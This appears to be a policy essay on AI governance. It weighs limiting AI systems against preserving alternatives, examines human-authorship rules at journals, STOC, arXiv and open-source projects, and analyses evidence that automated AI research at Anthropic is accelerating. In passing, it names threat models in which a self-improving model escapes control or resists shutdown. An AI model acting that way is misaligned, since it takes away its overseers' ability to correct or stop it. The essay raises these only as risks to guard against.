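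Some ways of building resilience could make the worst case more likely. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour open models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several competing regulators. They concede that such measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. The writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. DNA screening and security testing would help even if the essay's forecast were wrong, so that suspicion is no reason to reject them. It is a stronger objection to open models, because nobody can recall one after its release.

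Keeping alternatives can also make it possible to limit AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers emergencies in which a government would have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. Officials would hesitate to order this if hospitals could not function in the meantime, and the delay would give the system longer to spread. The order is easier to give if hospitals can work on paper for a week.

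### Questions that decide between limiting and preserving

Whether to limit a system or preserve alternatives to it depends largely on four questions. The answers are very different for a hospital that uses an AI work system to analyse its clinical studies and a lab that uses a similar model for recursive self-improvement.

| Question | The hospital's research software | The lab's self-improving model |
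|---|---|---|
| Does the harm come from the system's existence or from reliance on it? | Reliance: a wrong analysis hurts nobody until doctors act on it | Existence: the model could escape, or a thief could copy it, before any customer used it |
| Can people undo the harm? | Usually, if the hospital keeps the raw data, but not after a wrong treatment has killed someone | Perhaps not, if the model resists shutdown |
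| Can those affected refuse? | The hospital can, and patients can decline to join a study | No, since the danger extends to people everywhere |
| Does competition destroy the alternative? | Partly: a rival that dismisses its statisticians may publish sooner | Probably: a lab that keeps people in charge of each step may fall behind |

The answers favour keeping alternatives at the hospital. The hospital should let the software work, keep statisticians who can repeat an analysis without it, and store the data in a format that other programs can read. Where harm would be irreversible, one narrow limit still makes sense: the hospital could refuse to change any patient's treatment until a statistician had independently reproduced the main result.

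Applied to the lab's model, the same questions support setting a limit before the work begins, because there may be no remedy afterwards. The case for that limit is stronger the more likely the model is to escape human control. Someone who thinks today's agents are far from able to escape could reasonably ask for tests and early warnings first, which is roughly the approach of Kapoor and colleagues.

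The value of a limit also depends on what other developers do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the capability. That is a good argument against relying on a limit alone, but those months could still be useful because defenders need time to prepare.

Many systems fall between the hospital's software and the lab's model. An agent with strong hacking skills, for example, endangers people who never chose to use it, but a hospital can patch its software before an attack and restore its records from backups afterwards. A short delay before release, with early access for defenders, would combine a limit with preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this combination in principle, and write that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

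### Keeping alternatives alive under competition

The most serious objection to relying on alternatives is that organizations drop them when keeping them is voluntary. For example, a hospital group that saves $2 million a year by dismissing its standby staff may not face the failure they guard against for decades. In most years it will look better run than a competitor that kept its standby staff.

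The group may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose that in a failure its staff would prevent $45 million in losses, $15 million of them to the group and the rest to patients and neighbouring hospitals. The group would then recover the cost of the staff only if the yearly chance of failure exceeded 2/15, or 13.3%. At a chance of 10%, the staff would save $4.5 million a year on average, but only $1.5 million of that would be the group's, so it would have a financial reason to let them go. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report on the same problem, saying that individual organisations invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread.

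The decline can also reinforce itself. As more hospitals give up their engineers, fewer people train for the work, and the hospitals that still employ engineers have to pay more for them.

A mandate removes the advantage of cutting the standby, because every competitor has to keep one. British financial firms must already identify their important services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. Shelby points out that both sets of rules already cover AI, but firms often check an AI system for accuracy and fairness without asking what would happen if they lost it. A hospital regulator could copy these rules and require the results of a drill, since a written plan costs almost nothing to produce.

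Large buyers can get some of the same effect through procurement rules. A national health service could require AI suppliers to give notice before they withdraw a model and to deliver code that another company can maintain. It could test whether the code is maintainable by hiring a competitor to make a small change before paying the final instalment. A single hospital would have much less bargaining power.

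Public money suits alternatives that many institutions share, such as university computing or a common pool of engineers. If ten hospital groups shared one $2 million team, each would pay $200,000, and the team would be worth having even if the yearly chance of failure were only about 0.4%. But sharing saves this much only if the groups need help at different times. When a supplier withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to in June, all its customers lose it on the same day. The team would have to be large enough to help every group at once, which would use up much of the saving.

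All three remedies require competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the American federal government has done such work poorly in the past. An order to a few AI companies is easier because the president can issue it alone. They warn that if policymakers neglect resilience now, they will have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

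At a frontier developer, keeping alternatives largely means limiting the systems. The alternative to a self-improving model is research that people direct. A hospital can keep its engineers on standby while the agent works at full speed, but people cannot direct research that has moved ahead without them. A law requiring every lab to keep people in charge would therefore be a form of pacing, because it would slow the research down.

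## Should research and code have a human author?

Outside the frontier labs, journals, software projects and university hiring committees can each insist on a human role by refusing work that lacks a human author. They can do this without stopping anyone's research.

The person who produced a piece of work used to be the one who understood it and answered for it, because someone who had spent a year on a proof could normally explain it and would defend it. With an AI work system, a hospital engineer can sign for a change to the dispensing software without having written or even understood it. Whether a rule should require a person to produce the work, understand it or answer for it depends on the purpose of requiring a human author.

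### Someone to answer for errors

Journals do not accept AI systems as authors, mainly because an author must answer for mistakes, which a program cannot do. *Nature* barred AI authors in January 2023 and asked researchers to document their use of language models. *Science* at first banned AI-written text, then in November 2023 allowed it with disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also bars AI authors and asks for disclosure. ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, restricts authorship to people.

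The repository arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, lets researchers use AI and asks them to report significant use. It holds every listed author responsible for the whole paper. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, described a narrower test in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026), saying a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output.

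This argument requires a named person who loses something if the work is wrong, no matter who typed it. That justifies refusing unsigned work, but not stopping a developer from building the system. Disclosing the use of AI adds little, since the author is responsible for an error whichever tool made it.

A signature means little, however, if the signer has no time to check the work. Suppose the hospital's engineer can carefully read 1,000 lines of code a day and the agent writes 5,000. The hospital can leave 4,000 lines unused, hire four more engineers, or let the engineer sign for code that nobody has read. The last option is the cheapest, but it gives the hospital someone to blame without making patients safer. A rule that requires signatures therefore needs to limit how much one person may sign for.

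### Someone who understands the result

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has such a limit for its 2027 edition and also tests whether authors understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason. AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing why anyone studies them, and people who submit such papers could not answer basic questions about them at the conference. The organisers call the rules experiments:

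- Nobody may appear as an author on more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that authors stand behind them and reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but must disclose how.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to present each paper in a video, though AI may help with the slides and editing. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, earlier work, main ideas and difficulties. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

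Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules. The public list showed 1,665 in November, against about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies, so it is hard to say how many papers the rules deterred. A limit of five papers restrains only very productive authors, not newcomers who submit one each. Even if only one of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read, and watching every video once would take the committee roughly 700 hours.

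A conference whose members come to learn from one another can reasonably require people to understand the work they submit. That understanding matters less to someone who only wants to use a result. A programmer can adopt a faster algorithm that is known to be correct even if the person who submitted it cannot explain it. Understanding matters more when a user has to judge whether a result applies. A dosing formula may be correct for adults but dangerous for newborns, and a doctor who doesn't know its assumptions will not recognize the danger.

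In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for mathematics in the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) propose a general principle that people must stay responsible for knowing what a result means, deciding how much it matters and vouching that it is correct, however much AI contributes. Even this broad principle concerns what people do with AI's output. It would affect what developers may build only if systems produced consequential work faster than anyone could understand it, which is a question about oversight.

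### When a computer has checked the proof

A proof written in Lean might seem to need no author, because a computer has checked every step and nobody has to trust the writer. The strongest test of that view so far is an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. It proves that the pure quantum version of the theory is well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who accepted it in November 2026.

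Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The committee did not have to check the steps of the proof. OpenAI first proposed to test its claim with a formal theorem that was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

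When a computer checks a proof, a person has to vouch only for the statement being proved, not for the steps. That is a far smaller job, and someone other than the author can do it. For a proof that a chip multiplies correctly, this may be the only human work required.

Mathematicians often want more from a proof than its conclusion. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-verified AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects reaching that understanding to be arduous. It is restricting what it rewards, but anyone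 can still use AI on the remaining problems.

### Credit and careers

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this because it checks the proof, not the bibliography. The people who did the earlier work, and readers who wanted to trace an idea, needed a proper list of sources, which a journal can require of every submission, whether a human or an AI wrote it. A label saying that AI wrote the proof would not have helped them.

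The committee had held back the proof while checking its correctness and attribution, and some researchers objected. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful. But it decided that the wider physics community should set any such policy, and on 25 November it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

Hiring also depends on credit. Papers in theoretical computer science list authors alphabetically, so hiring committees already had trouble telling who did what. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, also worries that departments may end up rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also ask committees to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands these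 works. A blackboard talk would be one way to do this.

Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes limiting the number of papers as common in Europe, where the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants' records on a few attached publications. She concludes that applicants need care only about their best three papers, but writing more still improves their chances. Suppose one AI-assisted paper in ten turns out excellent by luck. Someone who writes three has one chance in a thousand that all three are excellent, while someone who writes 30 has about a 59% chance of having at least three excellent ones. The proposal's test of understanding is therefore more important than its limit on papers, because luck and volume do not help a candidate answer questions.

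*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) goes further in the same direction, proposing that mathematics give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. All these proposals change how institutions judge people. Since universities can change their hiring rules, protecting careers would be a poor reason to hold back a proof, let alone a medicine.

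### How much a repository can take

The volume of submissions is a problem even for arXiv, a repository that does not rank anyone. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

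arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Ten people who write all their papers together could post 20 a month. STOC's limit counts every listed author, so the same ten could submit five papers there.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind arXiv's limit on submissions. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many were written. She argues that arXiv has now imposed a similar limit by rule, based on what its volunteer moderators can handle, so the pace at which science enters the record depends on their free time. She adds that work done with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results.

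That is a fair complaint against a permanent limit. A researcher with a third good paper in October would have had to wait, and rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. But moderators have only so much time, and without a limit good papers would wait in the same queue as bad ones. The better long-term answer is to increase the capacity to check papers. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and AI, will give every submission an AI-generated review that looks for errors such as gaps in proofs and unsupported claims.

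### Rights that only people can hold

American copyright law protects only what a person has authored. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused the computer scientist Stephen Thaler a copyright in a picture because he had named a machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office explained in January 2025 that people can own the parts they wrote themselves and their creative arrangement or alteration of AI output, but that a prompt alone does not give them enough control over the result. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and leave it out of their claim. Other countries can decide differently, as Britain did in a 1988 statute that treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

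Patent law has a similar rule. *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) established that only a human can be an inventor under American law. November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. To be an inventor, a person must have formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A chemist who asks an agent for a drug against a disease and receives a molecule she had never thought of may not meet that test. If she alters the molecule in an important way, she has a much better case.

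Under these laws, people can make and sell AI-generated work, but they cannot stop others from copying it. In mathematics that hardly matters, since nobody can patent a theorem and an average AI result costs a few hundred dollars. In medicine it could matter a lot, because the expensive step is the clinical trial, and a company that expects rivals to copy its drug may never pay for one. The company therefore has a reason to keep chemists involved, or to exaggerate what they did. The patent office generally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so a false claim might be discovered only years later in a lawsuit.

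The legal rule about who can own a result is therefore not in itself a reason to want a person to have made it. If legislators decided that companies needed protection for AI-discovered drugs, they could grant a few years of exclusive sales without requiring a human inventor.

### Software projects that refuse AI code

Copyright matters more directly to open-source projects, which publish their code and let others reuse it under a licence. A project has to know that contributors had the right to give it their code. An AI system may reproduce someone else's program from its training data, and parts that no person authored may have no owner who could enforce the licence. Three well-known projects have responded very differently:

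| Project | Rule | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system | Since April 2024, no contributions made with the help of AI language tools | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| NetBSD, another operating system | Since May 2024, AI-generated code counts as "tainted" and needs written approval from the project's core team | Uncertain origin and licensing |
| Linux kernel, the central part of Linux | AI-assisted code is welcome if a person reviews it, certifies the right to submit it and takes full responsibility; an "Assisted-by" line names the tool | Only a person can make the legal certification |

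The Linux kernel requires a human to take responsibility for each contribution and to disclose the use of AI. Gentoo requires a person to have produced the work, but its ban on AI-generated contributions covers only Gentoo itself. It still distributes software whose developers use AI, including the Linux kernel, so its users run AI-assisted code.

Gentoo's objection to the quality of AI-generated code dates from before agents could edit whole files, and its council left room to revisit the policy. But reviewing AI-generated patches still burdens volunteers. A stranger can generate a plausible patch in minutes, and a maintainer may need an hour to find what is wrong with it. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. A small project can reasonably refuse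 AI-generated code for this reason alone, even if much of that code is good.

Supporters of Gentoo's ban also objected on ethical grounds that AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, use a great deal of energy and water, and make spam and fraud easier. If they are right, those are reasons not to build the systems at all, or at least not to build them that way. But the same objections would apply to a model that wrote no code, so they are not really arguments for human authorship. Laws on training data, energy and fraud would address them better.

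### Work worth doing for its own sake

Most of the arguments so far treat the human author as a means to something else, such as a correct result or a fair hiring decision. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks the activity itself matters. He argues that most true theorems have no direct practical use, so they are important only because people value them, and mathematicians may change what they value once proofs are easy to produce. This would not be cheating, just as appraisers would not be cheating if they lowered the price of gold after someone learned to make it from other metals. For Braverman, the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, whether they do it for insight, sport or the joy of the craft.

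Braverman also argues on practical grounds that a society in which machines do most of the thinking still needs people who can question the results, and that it won't have them unless enough people learn and practise mathematics. He thinks the cost is modest, since academic mathematical research in the United States employs only about 8,000 people. Whether people would otherwise lose the skill is a separate question.

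People who value doing research or writing code for its own sake could follow the example of chess. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Tournaments forbid players to consult them during a game, but anyone may build a stronger program, and players use such programs to prepare. A journal or competition for unaided human proofs could work the same way. The analogy fails where outsiders depend on the product, because a patient who needs a drug doesn't benefit from a chemist's joy in discovering it. This argument therefore supports creating and publicly funding places where people work without AI, but it doesn't justify letting anyone forbid others to use it.

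### Policing the rules without shutting people out

Critics say that nobody can enforce such rules, and they are mostly right about rules on how an author produced the work. Fortnow expects people to write misleading disclosures once departments use them to judge candidates. Penalties for careless use have a similar weakness. Suppose checking a paper takes 20 hours and a year's ban from arXiv is as bad for its author as losing 1,000 hours of work. A purely selfish author will check only if the chance that arXiv notices the neglect is above 2%. An invented reference is easy to notice, but as models make fewer such mistakes, authors who never read their papers will be harder to catch.

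An imperfect rule can still be useful, because most contributors to a volunteer project follow the rules they know about, and a maintainer can cite a rule to reject a suspicious patch without a long argument. But a ban on AI turns away contributors who admit to using it and accepts those who lie. A disclosure rule also rewards lying if disclosing AI use lowers an author's chances of acceptance.

Rules about understanding are easier to enforce, because an examiner can question the author. STOC's recorded video is a weak test, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A live conversation is harder to fake. An author who studies the AI's explanation until she can answer unexpected questions has gained the understanding that the rule was meant to secure.

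The objection that bans exclude people is harder to answer. In *Where we're at*, a mailing list post, Loiacono doubts that anyone can sort papers into human-written and AI-generated. He asks how to classify a non-native speaker's text after AI has improved its grammar, or a paper AI wrote about experiments people carried out. Detection software makes the unfairness worse. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren.

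The newer rules partly avoid this problem. STOC does not require authors to disclose minor corrections to grammar or clarity, and it considers requests for exceptions to any of its policies. But a spoken test creates a disadvantage for somebody who writes excellent papers with AI's help but speaks halting English. She may give a poor talk, and a reviewer may reject her paper because of it without considering the mathematics. In a fairer version, reviewers would use the talk to judge whether the author understands the work and would ignore how fluently she speaks.

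Software projects can avoid most of this exclusion by requiring only that a person take responsibility for the code. A programmer who cannot use a keyboard might direct an agent by voice and check its changes line by line. Gentoo would have to refuse her code, but the Linux kernel could accept it on the same terms as anyone else's.

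## Does automated AI research speed itself up?

People who want special limits on AI research mostly think it differs from other fields because its product can do the research. A better model could help build the next one sooner, which could help build the one after that sooner still. If this feedback loop is strong, a rule written for today's pace could be obsolete within months. If it is weak, AI companies are automating their work much as other companies are, and the case for singling them out depends on other dangers.

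Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods that go into a model. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. The question is therefore whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress with a roughly fixed stock of computers.

### A model of the loop

Economists who study innovation use a short equation for research. Let *S* be software efficiency, or how much a company can get from a given amount of computing hardware, and let *L* be research labour. Then

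growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant, and λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the time the same team needs for the next 1% gain.

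While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips. *L* is then proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β) = S^(β(r − 1)), where r = λ / β

The ratio *r* is the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If it is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use:

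| r | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time until progress is ten times faster | Total gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | Never | – |
| 1.0 | None | Never | – |
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | About 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.4 | × 1.32 | About 17 months | About 300-fold |
| 1.9 | × 1.87 | About 9 months | About 13-fold |

An *r* only slightly above 1 therefore implies much less acceleration than it might seem to. At an *r* of 1.2, software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient before progress ran ten times faster, and its efficiency might reach a physical limit first.

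The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper uses the same equation with different letters. It takes λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than now.

That projection depends heavily on the starting rate. A doubling every 4.5 months is roughly a sixfold gain each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate of about that size and older ones nearer threefold. If the starting rate is threefold a year, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

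The equation also stops making sense soon after the point that people quote. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings occur within about 19 months, only two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, point out that frictions in real systems bend such a curve into an S-shape well before infinity, but that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

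However, the 17-month projection leaves out an initial jump because it starts from today's speed. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of research. If AI systems became as good as experts and cost no more to run than they do now, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Even with *r* below 1, such an increase could produce a burst of progress that then faded.

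### Diminishing returns

The estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider:

| Subfield | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|
| First | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Second | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Third | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Only one of the three ranges excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. This proxy is crude because it counts a doctoral student with one paper the same as someone who did research full-time for a whole career, and it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas mattered.

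The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. A likely explanation is that computing power grew at the same time. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs and small gains in little ones, so some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may have come from additional computing power. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would fall just below 1. However, Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β from the same data, so a lower λ might come with a lower β.

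Other omissions make the estimate too low, which weakens the sceptics' case. Most studies ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also consider only the number of researchers, although a more capable model might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would reach.

In computer chips, farming and drug development, societies have needed far more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, which gives some reason to doubt that automated AI research would speed itself up. But the workforce in those fields grew slowly. Chan and colleagues note that a hundredfold increase in American researchers took seven decades, whereas a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The estimates favour an *r* above 1, though not strongly, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation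 has physical limits.

### Experiments that need computers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as other AI work. Whether the chip shortage would stop automated research from speeding itself up depends on how large the tests have to be.

Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. If experiments can stay the same size, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so research effort doubles and the loop runs as the model predicts.

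If a useful experiment must instead be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run, better software helps much less. It reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also makes the largest run more powerful in the same proportion. Useful experiments must then grow to match, so the company can run only as many as before. Doubling the researchers then raises effort by a factor of only 1.4. In the equation, λ in effect falls from 1.40 to 0.70, *r* drops to about 0.7, and progress slows.

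Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments can be misleading because some methods work only at large scale. Yet researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and a much larger research workforce might find better ways to do this.

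Training data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers increasingly train models on model-generated attempts at tasks, which a program checks. This works better for AI research, where an agent can change code and measure the result within hours, than for biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

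### Tasks and training runs that stay slow

Some research tasks may be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Choosing which experiments to run is a good candidate for the remaining tenth, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people still do most of it.

That ceiling rises as the human share shrinks. If the share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up would double to twentyfold. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) modelled automation of both software and hardware research and found that growth could still explode if automation advanced fast enough. Their result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

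Training runs also take time, now sometimes three months or more. Even if a lab's agents did everything else instantly, the lab could finish only four such runs a year, one after another. To progress ten times as fast as today, it would have to achieve what now takes a year in less than half the length of one run.

Companies can get around this by improving a finished model repeatedly with further training, which takes less time than starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. The second approach helps less if developers use the efficiency gains to train a more capable model instead, as they mostly have. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time either approach could save.

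None of these frictions clearly prevents an intelligence explosion, but the 17-month projection assumes that all of them except diminishing returns are absent.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has automated only part of its research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

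To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. The data included models that Anthropic had not released. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
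| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The company thus made in one year roughly the progress that would have taken two years at its former pace. The tests consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR was unsure how far the result extends to messier work. Anthropic's models also get nearly perfect scores on more and more of these tests, which makes further progress harder to see.

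METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

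Even if that guess is right, it does not show that the loop sustains itself. AI could double the pace of research once without accelerating it further. Economists call it self-sustaining acceleration when AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or training compute, and an explosion driven by software requires this. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet reached that point but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

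### Can outsiders trust the assessment?

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment but did not pay for it, as METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR did use free tokens from Anthropic for its analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

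It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or low figure for the speed-up from AI. A high figure helped its chief executive, who was using the speed of automated research to argue for a slowdown. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August had described the speed-up as large but short of a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

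The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The redactions are a more serious problem. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks that it could not publish, which an outsider would need to estimate *r* or check the 80%. METR admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Because METR published its method and a range of estimates, readers have good reason to accept that progress on the tests sped up, but they have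 to take the explanation largely on trust.

### Another explanation for the doubling

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes the most substantial challenge to METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by large-scale trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-off gain from the new training method a year later.

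Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this more believable. The research group found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is about why progress was still fast a year later, and its reasons for that figure are redacted.

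A jump in model size could also explain some of the apparent acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a steeper line afterwards, which fitted quite well. On that fit, progress was 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it. That would still be a large acceleration, but it leaves less for automated research to explain.

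If a new training method caused a single change in pace, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new pace. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should keep getting steeper even without faster growth in compute. One year of scattered data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

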